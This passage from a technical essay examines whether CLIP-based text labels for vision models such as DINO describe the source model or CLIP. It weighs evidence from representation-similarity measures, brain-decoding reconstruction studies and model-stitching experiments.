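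The second comparison avoids part of this problem by changing one element of the prompt at a time. On a scale where a fitting prompt scores about 23, replacing the right class name with a wrong one lowered the score by 5.91 on average over six datasets. Keeping the class name and replacing a fitting description with an absurd one ("a bird with blue wheels") lowered it by only 0.23. On a dataset of flowers, the absurd descriptions scored slightly higher than the fitting ones. A prompt that contains only "striped" has no class name, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, they make it likely that a probe trained on CLIP's scores for an attribute learns, in good part, which kinds of object CLIP associates with that attribute.

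### Which published tests a class-only model could pass

The ranking of ImageNet classes for "in a tree" is based on each class's average score. A source model that encoded only the class would reproduce CLIP's class averages, and so almost the same ranking as CLIP. The example is therefore not evidence that DINO represents trees or perching separately from the kinds of animal involved.

The same holds for sorting ImageNet photographs into broader groups such as salamanders and turtles, because the fine-grained class determines the group. The result is still informative for DINO, which was trained without classes but whose vectors evidently separate them. The words that Moayeri and colleagues generated from class vectors don't rule out a class-only model either, because each word only had to be relevant to its class.

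The RIVAL10 attributes are a harder case. The overall AUROC of 0.8 is lower than the 0.95 in the invented example, so correlation with class could account for much of it. That would also explain why parts, which follow the class closely, did best and colours, which vary within a class, did worst. But colours may also have done badly because CLIP is a poor guide to colour. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their CLIP model may have reduced colour sensitivity.

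One could check this directly with the annotations by giving every image the average annotation of its class, computing the AUROC of those averages, and counting only AUROC above that baseline as evidence of something beyond class. A simpler check would be to test each attribute within a single class, such as a particular colour among trucks.

Moayeri and colleagues do offer some evidence of this kind. They sorted photographs within a class by their scores for a phrase. For "red food", the highest-ranked class was the American lobster, and its lowest-ranked images were of uncooked lobsters. For "in snow", the lowest-ranked images within each class lacked the usual snowy setting. A source model that encoded only an image's class would give all the images in a class the same score, so it could not produce either ordering. This evidence is limited to a handful of illustrated cases, without an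 error rate.

Results on images outside ImageNet are also hard to explain by class alone. A class-only model would have to assign every texture or colour patch to some ImageNet class. It might get a yellow patch right by treating it as a lemon, but such luck seems unlikely to produce accuracy far above chance on textures, colours and shapes together. The map trained on class names does worse on these tasks, which also suggests that fitting CLIP's image vectors preserves information that is lost when fitting class names.

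### Forced choice among candidate words

Even if every probe were perfect, a text label would depend on which other words were candidates. The ranking always has a top entry, even for a vector of random numbers. Balasubramanian and colleagues ask TextSpan for ten descriptions of each component, so it likewise returns ten whether or not they fit. For one DeiT component picked at random, with ImageNet class names as the candidates, the ten included "filing cabinet", "bathtub", "dining table" and "bookstore", but also "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich terrier". Most of these suggest indoor scenes, but one cannot tell from the list alone whether the wolf and the terrier reflect a second role of the component or were merely the best candidates left.

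The vocabulary also limits the kinds of concepts that labels can express. If a component responds to curved edges but the candidate labels are all class names, its labels will be the names of classes whose members have curved edges. A reader would probably conclude that the component responds to objects.

Least squares also distorts the labels in a subtler way, because it shrinks the scores for some phrases more than others. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in CLIP's score for a phrase that the source model's features can predict. When CLIP's score is some distance above its average, the aligned score is on average only $R^2$ times that distance above it. In an invented example, CLIP scores a photograph of a handwritten note on a kitchen table 0.06 above average for "handwriting" and 0.03 above average for "kitchen", and both averages are 0.20. If $R^2$ is 0.1 for handwriting and 0.8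 for kitchens, the expected aligned scores are 0.206 and 0.224. The source model's label would then be "kitchen", even though CLIP's own label would be "handwriting".

In this case the shift favours the rival view, because the label changed to something the source model represents better. But when the source model can predict none of the candidates well, all the scores stay close to their averages, and the phrase with the highest average over the training photographs tends to win. That phrase reflects CLIP and ImageNet, and gives almost no information about the photograph or the source model. The label looks the same in either case, so a user would need to see $R^2$ for the winning phrase, or the scores that the same procedure gives to shuffled features, to judge how far to trust it.

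### What the training images allow the map to produce

The alignment map can also impose content through the photographs used to fit it. Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about pictures reconstructed from brain scans. In several recent methods, researchers record a person's brain activity with fMRI while the person looks at photographs, fit a linear regression from the activity to CLIP features, and pass the predicted features to an image generator. The brain takes the place of the source model, and the pictures can closely resemble what the person saw.

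Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two such methods that had performed well on the Natural Scene Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain samples per person. They ran the methods again on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images come from different categories than its training images. The methods still produced realistic pictures, but the pictures no longer matched what people had seen. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic images that had little to do with the shapes. An older method, which used features from the middle layers of an image classifier and no text, gave faithful results on both datasets. This shows that the brain recordings did contain the missing information.

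Shirakawa and colleagues traced the problem partly to the training images. The CLIP text features of the Natural Scene Dataset fell into about 40 clusters, which could each be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the training and test images shared these clusters. So they removed one cluster at a time from the training data, refitted the regression, and checked whether the predicted features for images from the missing cluster were closest to that cluster's average. Accuracy was often 0%, below the 1 in 40 expected from guessing. The predictions tended to move into other clusters, as if the regression were a classifier that sorts everything into categories it has already seen. Accuracy was much higher with the same amount of training data but no cluster held out.

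They explain this with a property of linear regression. When every output uses the same inputs, one can write the prediction for a new brain pattern as

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i ,$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the CLIP features of the training images and the weights $m_i$ depend on how the new pattern relates to the training patterns. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of training targets. If those targets occupy only a small part of CLIP's space, the predictions have to stay there too, whatever the brain activity contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

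A common way of scoring predictions hid the failure. It asks whether a predicted vector is closer to the right image's features than to those of another test image. Suppose the test images fall evenly into $k$ categories, the method guesses within a category, and it succeeds with probability $q$ when the other image is from a different category. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)q .$$

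With two categories and $q=1$ this is 75%, and with ten it is 95%, although the method has no information beyond the category. This is the same problem as in the zebra example, in a different field. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on reconstructing mental images, similarly says that as the output depends less on the brain data, it approaches the generator's typical image for the inferred class, which can still score well on CLIP-based measures.

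How much of this applies to alignment maps depends on the number of training samples relative to target dimensions. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, show that the limit is strict whenever there are fewer samples than dimensions. Their experiment used 1,200 training images and a feature space with around a million dimensions. They compared the error of the actual predictions with the error of the best possible weighted sum of the training targets, which can be computed without brain data. For natural photographs, this unavoidable error made up 70% of the total.

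Text-to-concept is in a far better position. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs and CLIP's joint space has only a few hundred dimensions, so the photographs almost certainly span the whole space and the strict limit does not apply. ImageNet may also have enough categories. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, the number of training clusters needed to recognise a new one grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. However, many of those classes are similar, such as the dog breeds, so a thousand overstates the variety. Alignment maps also start from network features, which lack the measurement noise of a brain scan, and ordinary text labels involve no image generator that could fill in missing detail.

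Even if ImageNet spans CLIP's space, its photographs may vary very little along some directions, which is a weaker form of the same limit. CLIP's score for "the digit three" probably varies across these photographs mostly for reasons unrelated to threes, and the map learns to predict that variation. The hold-out test from the brain studies would show how serious this problem is. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps on a subset of ImageNet's classes, but this isn't an equivalent test because they chose the classes at random, which would normally leave some dogs in the training set when others are missing. A closer equivalent would be to fit the map to CLIP without any photographs of animals and see whether animals still receive animal labels.

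### The reply from the other side

Those who think the labels describe the source model have a good answer to the central argument. No vision model's features come with words attached, so anyone who names a direction has to bring the vocabulary from outside. Researchers usually collect example images of a concept and find the direction that separates them from other images, called a concept activation vector. Moayeri and colleagues present text-to-concept as a way to avoid collecting the examples.

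Suppose annotators mark each photograph with $y=1$ if it shows stripes and $y=0$ otherwise. The least-squares probe for their marks has the direction $\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)$, which is the earlier formula with $y$ in place of CLIP's score. Few people would say this probe describes the annotators instead of the network. The annotators defined the concept, but whether the probe works on new photographs depends on what the network represents.

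This reply defeats the objection in the strong form that Sammani and colleagues give it. If the labels described only CLIP, changing the source model would not change them. But accuracy on handwritten digits varied between source models that shared the same text vectors. The labels can describe the source model even though their definitions come from outside it, because naming anything involves using an outside definition.

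The two probes are still not equivalent, because people and CLIP can disagree about what counts as striped. One can write CLIP's score as $s_t=a\,y+e$, where $a$ is a constant and $e$ is everything in the score that the human marks do not account for. The direction for "striped" then splits in two:

$$Wt=a\,\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)+\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(f,e).$$

The $y$ term is the human probe multiplied by a constant. The $e$ term is a probe for CLIP's departures from human judgement, and it has an effect only where the source model's features can predict those departures.

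If DINO's vectors carry little information about writing, the labels can't reproduce CLIP's typographic errors on individual signs, but they could still reproduce the average effect of those errors. If CLIP scores many shopfronts highly for "bakery" because of their signs, and DINO represents shopfronts, then shopfronts in general will score higher for "bakery". Errors unrelated to anything in the source model drop out, so an aligned feature could even be a better guide to a property than CLIP's own vector. Errors that associate an attribute with a class are the most likely to survive, because source models represent ImageNet's classes well.

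Human labels can suffer from the same confusion between attribute and class, but the people who collect them can control for it. To build a probe for stripes, they can gather striped and plain examples of the same kinds of object, so that class doesn't help distinguish them. The alignment map has no such step. It defines every phrase from one set of photographs, with whatever correlations that set contains.

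A probe trained on human labels also tests for a concept that someone chose beforehand, and its error rate can be measured. Choosing "striped" as a text label further implies that it suits the photograph better than thousands of other phrases. That ranking depends on how CLIP's text encoder places the phrases relative to one another and on how well the source model predicts CLIP's score for each. DINO itself may well supply the information that makes "striped" a good label, but whether "striped" ranks above "zebra" or "savanna" depends a good deal on CLIP.

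## The view that the two models share most of their concepts

Whether "striped" is DINO's concept or CLIP's matters much less if both networks have learned the same concepts. The alignment map would then only have to match DINO's direction for stripes to CLIP's, and the label would be accurate for both models. CLIP's scores would still determine the direction, as the least-squares formula shows, but they would track a property that DINO also represents.

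Moayeri and colleagues lean towards this view. They found that linear maps between networks worked surprisingly well, even when the networks differed in architecture and training, and inferred that diverse models represent images in similar ways.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues turned a similar idea into a general prediction, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, summarise it as the prediction that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a common representation of the world, whether they learn from images, text or sound. The original evidence came from 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at language, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the way vision models such as DINOv2 arranged the images.

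Koepke and colleagues list the Rosetta Neurons, which Dravid and colleagues described in 2023, among the forerunners of this idea. Rosetta Neurons are units that correspond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. Their existence makes it plausible that a word like "striped" could name something in both DINO and CLIP. But the claim that the models share *most* of their concepts depends on what proportion of each model's units have such a counterpart, and their existence doesn't establish that proportion.

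### Measuring whether two models are alike

Researchers usually compare two models by measuring how each one arranges the same set of items. They can't compare the models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used with $k=10$, compares lists of neighbours. For each item $i$ out of $n$, let $N_k^f(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose vectors lie closest to it in model $f$, and $N_k^g(i)$ the corresponding list for model $g$. The score is the average share of the list that the two models have in common:

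$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^f(i)\cap N_k^g(i)|}{k}.$$

It is 1 if every list is the same in both models. Two unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average, by luck.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of items, near and far. One subtracts each model's average vector and then takes the dot product of every item with every other item. This gives a table $K$ for one model and a table $L$ for the other, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

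$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(f)\rVert_F\,\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(g)\rVert_F}.$$

The second form follows from a derivation in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025). Like the formula for the alignment map, it contains the covariance between the two models, $\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)$. The alignment map also multiplies by the inverse of $\mathrm{Cov}(f)$, which lets it draw on directions along which the source model's features hardly vary. CKA does not multiply by this inverse, so it depends mostly on the few directions in which the items differ most.

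An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose each model describes a photograph with a single number.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 1 | 3 |
| Donkey | 3 | 1 |
| Car | 20 | 20 |
| Van | 21 | 23 |
| Truck | 23 | 21 |

With $k=2$, each animal's nearest neighbours are the other two animals in both models, and the same holds for the vehicles, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. With $k=1$ the score is 0. The zebra's nearest neighbour is the horse in model A and the donkey in model B, and the nearest neighbours of the other five photographs also differ. CKA is 0.97 because the gap between animals and vehicles is much larger than the differences within each category. CKA and the score at $k=2$ therefore reflect the models' agreement about the two categories, while the score at $k=1$ reflects their disagreement about which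 photographs within a category are most alike.

Rotating a model's whole space doesn't change either measure. A high score therefore means that two models group photographs alike, but it can't show that either has a direction for stripes that stands out from its other directions. This limits how far any of the results below can support the claim that the models share *concepts*.

### What survives a correction for chance

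Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger models can score higher on such measures without being more alike. One reason is that the chance level of CKA rises with width, the number of values a model produces for each item. Under their simplest assumptions (independent random features that vary equally in all $d$ directions), the chance level is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of items. Two models with nothing in common would therefore score about 0.43 with 768 values per item and 1,024 items. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width, and is just under 0.01 for 1,024 items at $k=10$.

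The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so there are more chances of getting a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They assign the captions to the wrong images at random, repeat the whole search over layers, and note the best score. Doing this many times shows what the search finds when there is nothing to find. They take a threshold $c$ that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ to

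$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\Big).$$

If the threshold is 0.45, for instance, a raw score of 0.50 shrinks to 0.09, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After the correction, this fell to 0.45, and the researchers see no systematic increase with size. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on a common overall geometry, and rename the hypothesis after Aristotle to mark the difference.

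This result matters less for text labels than it may seem. The Platonic hypothesis describes a trend in which better models are more alike, but someone who labels DINOv2 through CLIP needs to know how alike those two models are now. The trend doesn't determine that, because similarity can be high even when the trend is flat, or low even when it is steep.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the contrast between local and overall agreement mixes up two differences, because the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are linked, whereas CKA also depends on numerical values such as distances. They therefore built a measure of overall structure that compares only links. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$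 items at the smallest total length. On the same 1,024 items and again 204 vision-language pairs, this overlap was above chance for every pair and generally grew with model capability.

The new measure is less global than its name suggests. Without ties, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. So, as one would expect, the two measures rank the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

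The part of the study that bears more directly on labels concerns distances. For each link that two models share, You and colleagues compared its length in one model, $d_f$, with its length in the other, $d_g$, after putting both models on a common scale. They then counted the link with a weight of

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\log d_f-\log d_g|}{\tau}\Big),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and practically nothing at $\tau=0.01$. Compared with counting every shared link in full, the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its value at $\tau=1$, 39.2% at $\tau=0.1$ and 5.8% at $\tau=0.01$. The spanning-tree score fell almost in step, to 5.5% at the last of these settings. The growth of agreement with model capability also faded as the standard became stricter.

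The 5.8% is less damaging than it looks, because $\tau=0.01$ requires agreement to within about 1%. The figures at the milder settings are roughly what one would get if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20%. This estimate is rough because the correction for chance and the search over layers also affect the scores. Whether 10 to 20% is a lot depends on how much the distances vary overall, and in spaces with hundreds of dimensions they often vary little.

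An alignment map can also correct some of these differences by stretching or shrinking directions, so two models could have quite different distances and still be linked by a good linear map.

### Agreement on categories and on details

Koepke and colleagues question how meaningful the surviving neighbour agreement is. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, the nearest items to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles in it, and two models can agree on them because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can have different neighbours that are both reasonable.

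To test this, the researchers kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the collection from which they drew each query's nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and in a language model, OpenLLaMA. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. Many of the matches that remained in the larger collections were near-copies that deduplication had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. When the researchers instead set $k$ to 1% of the collection, the score hardly changed. So the two models do arrange items similarly, but only at about the level of broad categories.

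The score dropped even when the collection grew to a million items from Wikipedia alone, the same source as the queries. The largest collection used web images instead, and this difference could account for part of the fall. When Koepke and colleagues had another model write descriptions of about 500 words for the million images, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew. Terse captions leave out details that a language model needs to place an image, but they don't seem to explain all of the fall.

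A subtler problem is that the neighbour score falls whenever an item has several equally good partners. In a separate experiment with up to twelve generated images per caption, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA for the same features stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. A low neighbour score alone therefore does not prove that the models disagree. The evidence for disagreement depends on a control comparison in the same growing Wikipedia collection. The score between two language models, or between two vision models, fell by at most half, while the score between text and images at $k=1$ fell about fiftyfold.

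The other two studies both take ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, so the "local" agreement that remains after correcting for chance may only be agreement about categories. Neither study used a larger collection, which could have tested this.

Some of Koepke and colleagues' results do not fit neatly with their summary that images and text share coarse structure but order the details differently. On ImageNet photographs, they correlated the distances between items in one model with the distances in the other. The correlation between a vision model and a language model was 51–58% of that between two vision models over all the photographs, and 77–85% within single ImageNet classes. If the differences were mostly in details inside a category, one would expect the within-class figure to be lower. Some of the differences must therefore concern how individual photographs from different classes relate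 to one another.

They also checked whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported has continued in newer language models. It partly holds when the models are ranked by how well they predict text, but fails when they are ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, where agreement with DINOv2 has levelled off. So there is little reason to expect that progress alone will make the details match.

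### Two image encoders

Nearly all of this evidence compares vision models with language models, whereas labelling DINOv2 through CLIP uses an alignment map between two image encoders that receive the same photographs. The step from images to words happens inside CLIP. The studies by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues include both DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder among their vision models, but each of the 204 pairs matches a vision model with a language model, so none compares DINOv2 with CLIP.

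The failures and successes across text and images are therefore not direct evidence for or against the view that DINOv2 and CLIP share most of their concepts. Koepke and colleagues also compared OpenLLaMA with CLIP's image encoder instead of DINOv2, and as the collection grew, the score fell in the same way. Even an image encoder that learned from captions doesn't arrange photographs as a language model arranges their descriptions, at least in fine detail, which shows how separate this question is from whether two image encoders share concepts.

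The most relevant comparison is one of their controls, in which they measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score between DINOv2-base and the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 as the Wikipedia collection grew to a million images. They plot the scores for this pair but do not give exact values. Their description indicates that the score was lower than for two DINOv2 models of different sizes, which agreed on the single nearest neighbour of 35–45% of the images. As in the other controls, the score fell by no more than half across the full range of collection sizes.

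DINOv2 and CLIP thus pick different nearest neighbours for more than half of the images. The two DINOv2 models, which share a training recipe, also disagree more often than not. Picking the same image out of a million by luck would happen about once in a million tries. The agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP falls by at most half as the collection grows a thousandfold, so it can't be only about broad categories, and the two image encoders must share a good deal of finer structure as well.

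Near-copies may make this result look stronger than it is. If the collection contains a slightly cropped version of a picture, almost any image encoder will pick it as the nearest neighbour, whatever concepts the encoder has. Such copies remained after duplicates were removed, and a larger collection contains more of them. Measuring the share of queries that have a near-copy would show how much of the stability these copies explain.

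In other comparisons in the same paper, pairs of vision models scored 0.48–0.68 with one photograph per ImageNet class and 0.73–0.82 with twenty, because every model could then fill its list of neighbours with photographs of the same class. With only one photograph per class, the scores depended more on the models' size and family. None of these figures is specifically for CLIP, but they suggest that a collection with many examples per class, like the one used to fit an alignment map, makes vision models look more alike than they are on finer distinctions.

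### How well one model's features predict the other's

The similarity measures describe the two spaces as they are. An alignment map can reweight the source model's numbers first, so how well those numbers predict CLIP's is more relevant. Moayeri and colleagues measured this for many pairs of vision models, on ImageNet photographs they had not used to fit the maps.

Their first measure, $R^2$, covers all the target model's features, not just the score for one phrase. In many cases it was above 0.6. It was higher for models with the same architecture or the same kind of training, as expected if their features are more alike. The researchers present the individual values as a colour chart and don't single out a figure for maps into CLIP.

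An $R^2$ of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. It is also an average, so the map can reach 0.6 while missing some concepts almost entirely, like handwriting in the earlier example.

The class-only source model from the zebra example would be a useful baseline. Its map sends each photograph to the average for its class, so its $R^2$ is the share of the target's variation that lies between classes. If that share were 0.5, a map with an $R^2$ of 0.6 would improve only slightly on knowing the class. If it were 0.2, most of what that map predicts would go beyond the class. The comparison needs only ImageNet's existing class labels.

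The other measure, retained accuracy, asks whether the target model's own classifier still works on the mapped features. One maps the source model's features into the target's space, applies the classifier there, and divides the resulting accuracy by the target model's usual accuracy:

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the target's classifier on mapped features}}{\text{accuracy of the target's classifier on its own features}}.$$

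If a model's classifier labels 75% of photographs correctly using the model's own features and 69% using features mapped from another model, the retained accuracy is 92%. By this measure, most of the tested vision models mapped well into CLIP's space. Moayeri and colleagues find this striking because CLIP was trained on different data and with text.

Retained accuracy is a poor measure of shared concepts because it depends only on which class the classifier picks. A source model that encoded only each image's class could even score above 100%, since class averages are easy to classify. Something similar may have happened with supervised vision transformers, which were more accurate through other models' classifiers than those models were themselves. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' richer and more informative features. On that reading, high retained accuracy reflects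 how much information the source model has about ImageNet's classes, and is little evidence of whether the two models organise that information in the same way.

One test compares individual directions. For each model, the researchers ranked the 40 directions along which its features vary most, then fitted a linear map between the two models' lists. If the models shared their main directions in the same order, the map would mostly connect direction 1 with direction 1, direction 2 with direction 2, and so on. The researchers measured how much of the map's weight connected directions whose ranks differed by at most five. The match was close among CLIP models, among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ResNets, but not among supervised vision transformers. A close match is better evidence of shared features than a high $R^2$, because it shows that the same directions are prominent in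 both models. But the reported figures only compare models within each of these groups, so they don't establish such a match between DINO and CLIP.

### Maps into CLIP and out of it

Maps from other vision models into CLIP retain accuracy well, but maps from CLIP into those models do not. If the two models had the same concepts, a map should work about equally well in both directions. Moayeri and colleagues also found that mapping CLIP's text vectors into a source model's space worked less well than mapping the source model's features into CLIP's. The similarity scores above can't reveal this asymmetry because they have the same value whichever model comes first.

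The researchers attribute the asymmetry to CLIP's smaller number of dimensions, which gives the regression fewer predictors. A linear map from a few hundred numbers can fill only a few hundred of the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50. Consistent with this explanation, they report that maps from smaller spaces into larger ones generally do worse.

The paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt that shared concepts are the whole explanation. It notes that the effective dimension of these spaces is relatively low, because many of a model's numbers are either noise or close to weighted sums of the others. If a few hundred directions account for most of the variation in a ResNet-50's features, CLIP has enough numbers to predict them, provided it holds the right information.

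Another explanation is that CLIP lacks some of the information. It learned to tell captions apart, and may have dropped visual details that captions seldom mention. Most source models beat CLIP on the small colour test, which fits this explanation. Retained accuracy may also put CLIP at a disadvantage, because it tests whether the mapped features still separate ImageNet's thousand classes, and every other model in the study learned from ImageNet. Many of those classes differ only in details such as the breed of a dog. Or CLIP may have the information in a form that a linear map can't extract.

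The small vision transformers could help distinguish the explanations because, as the paper notes, their spaces have fewer dimensions than CLIP's. If dimension causes the asymmetry, maps out of CLIP should do better than maps into it for these models. If CLIP lacks the information, maps out of it should do badly here too. Another test would keep only as many of each source model's main directions as CLIP has dimensions, then fit maps both into and out of CLIP. The answer matters for methods that need both kinds of map, such as the erasure test of Canizales and colleagues.

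On either explanation, the maps show that CLIP's concepts are closer to a subset of the source model's concepts than to an exact match. A source model's features linearly predict much of what CLIP encodes about ImageNet photographs, while CLIP's features predict less of what the source model encodes. A text label could therefore describe the source model correctly but incompletely, and some source features could have no counterpart in CLIP.

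The evidence for shared concepts is therefore strongest for kinds of objects. For a label such as "dog" or "vehicle", it hardly matters whether the concept is attributed to DINOv2 or to CLIP. The stable neighbour agreement between the two image encoders makes it likely that they also share some finer distinctions, but it doesn't show which ones. It is still unknown whether both models represent "striped" separately from "zebra", because none of these measures tests a named attribute while holding the class fixed.

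## What a successful map between two networks proves

Moayeri and colleagues infer that different vision models represent images in similar ways because linear maps between them succeed, and most users of text labels assume that a well-fitting map gives the right labels. A sceptic could reply that a map researchers can fit between almost any two networks may not depend much on what either network represents. Studies of model stitching have tested Moayeri and colleagues' inference more thoroughly than studies of CLIP have. Stitching uses a small trained layer to join the early part of one trained network to the late part of another.

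### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained networks hold the same visual information in different forms. They call two representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if there is a map $E$ such that $\phi'(x)\approx E\,\phi(x)$ for every image $x$. Such a map is informative only if it is *simple*, because whenever the image can be recovered from $\phi(x)$, $\phi'$ can be computed from the recovered image. Their stitching layer, a bank of linear filters, joined two half-networks and was trained on the original classification task while both halves stayed fixed. If the resulting hybrid classified as well as the original network, they counted the representations as equivalent.

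Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let $r$ be the early layers of one network, $A_{>\ell}$ the layers of another network $A$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error on a task. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(A),$$

where $s$ ranges over simple maps, usually linear ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their random starting point could replace each other's early layers at a cost of at most 3 percentage points of error. On ImageNet, the cost of joining a supervised network to a self-supervised one was at most 5 points. CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, so stitching made the networks look much more alike than CKA did.

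Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for what they call the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. To check that the stitching layer alone did not explain the results, they also stitched in an untrained network with random weights. The stitching penalty was high, especially at deep layers.

They count it as an advantage that stitching ignores features the task doesn't need. Adding a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. A low penalty is therefore evidence only about what the task requires, which for classification may be no more than keeping the classes apart. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) had raised a similar doubt. It found that layers near the output of two networks were similar overall, but that almost no small group of units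 in one matched a small group in the other, and it attributed the overall similarity to the shared output.

### Stitching networks that represent different things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference with networks whose information they controlled. They made four versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the first, each digit had its own background colour, so every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. In the second and third, digits and background colours were paired at random, and the correct answer was the digit in the second and the colour in the third. The fourth had only coloured squares, with no digits. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each version, then used a linear stitch to join the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver).

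The receiver in the first experiment had learned to classify digits and ignore colour. Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on images where colour and digit agreed. The receiver alone was 97.8% accurate on these images. When the networks were joined before the first residual block, accuracy rose to 99.9% with a sender trained on colours, and also with one trained only on plain squares. By the usual standard these networks are fully compatible, although one classifies by shape and the other by colour.

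Because the test images contain digits, a colour network may pass on some information about shape without using it. To rule out this defence of stitching, the researchers joined the plain-squares network to a receiver that had been trained on grey digits and had never seen a colour. They trained and tested the stitch on plain squares alone, so no image contained a digit. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

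They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 copies of each with a little noise added. This "clustered noise" represents nothing, but it also stitched successfully into the digit network. With a thousand clusters, it stitched into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the ImageNet-scale results as the percentage of first guesses that were correct. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet whose local textures no longer indicate the class, so a network has to rely on shape.

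| Sender | Receiver | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | Birdsong recordings | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

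The baseline is the receiver's unstitched accuracy on its own task, except in the top row, which uses the Stylized network's higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Noise can score 100% because sorting well-separated clusters is easier than sorting photographs, not because noise represents photographs better than the receiver does. An accuracy above the baseline can therefore occur when the two sides have no information in common.

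The cause of a failed stitch is ambiguous too. Stitches from the Stylized network into the ImageNet network never worked, and the noise stitches failed at the first two cuts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Stylized network separates its classes too poorly, and that longer training might have made the early noise stitches work.

Stitching also does not reliably show which of two representations is better, although Bansal and colleagues had hoped it would. With the cut before the first block, and on images where colour and digit agree, the plain-squares sender raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. But the digit sender also raised the plain-squares network's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each would count as better than the other. Stitching the digit network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, which suggests that even a linear stitch can raise accuracy by itself.

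### Why clusters are enough

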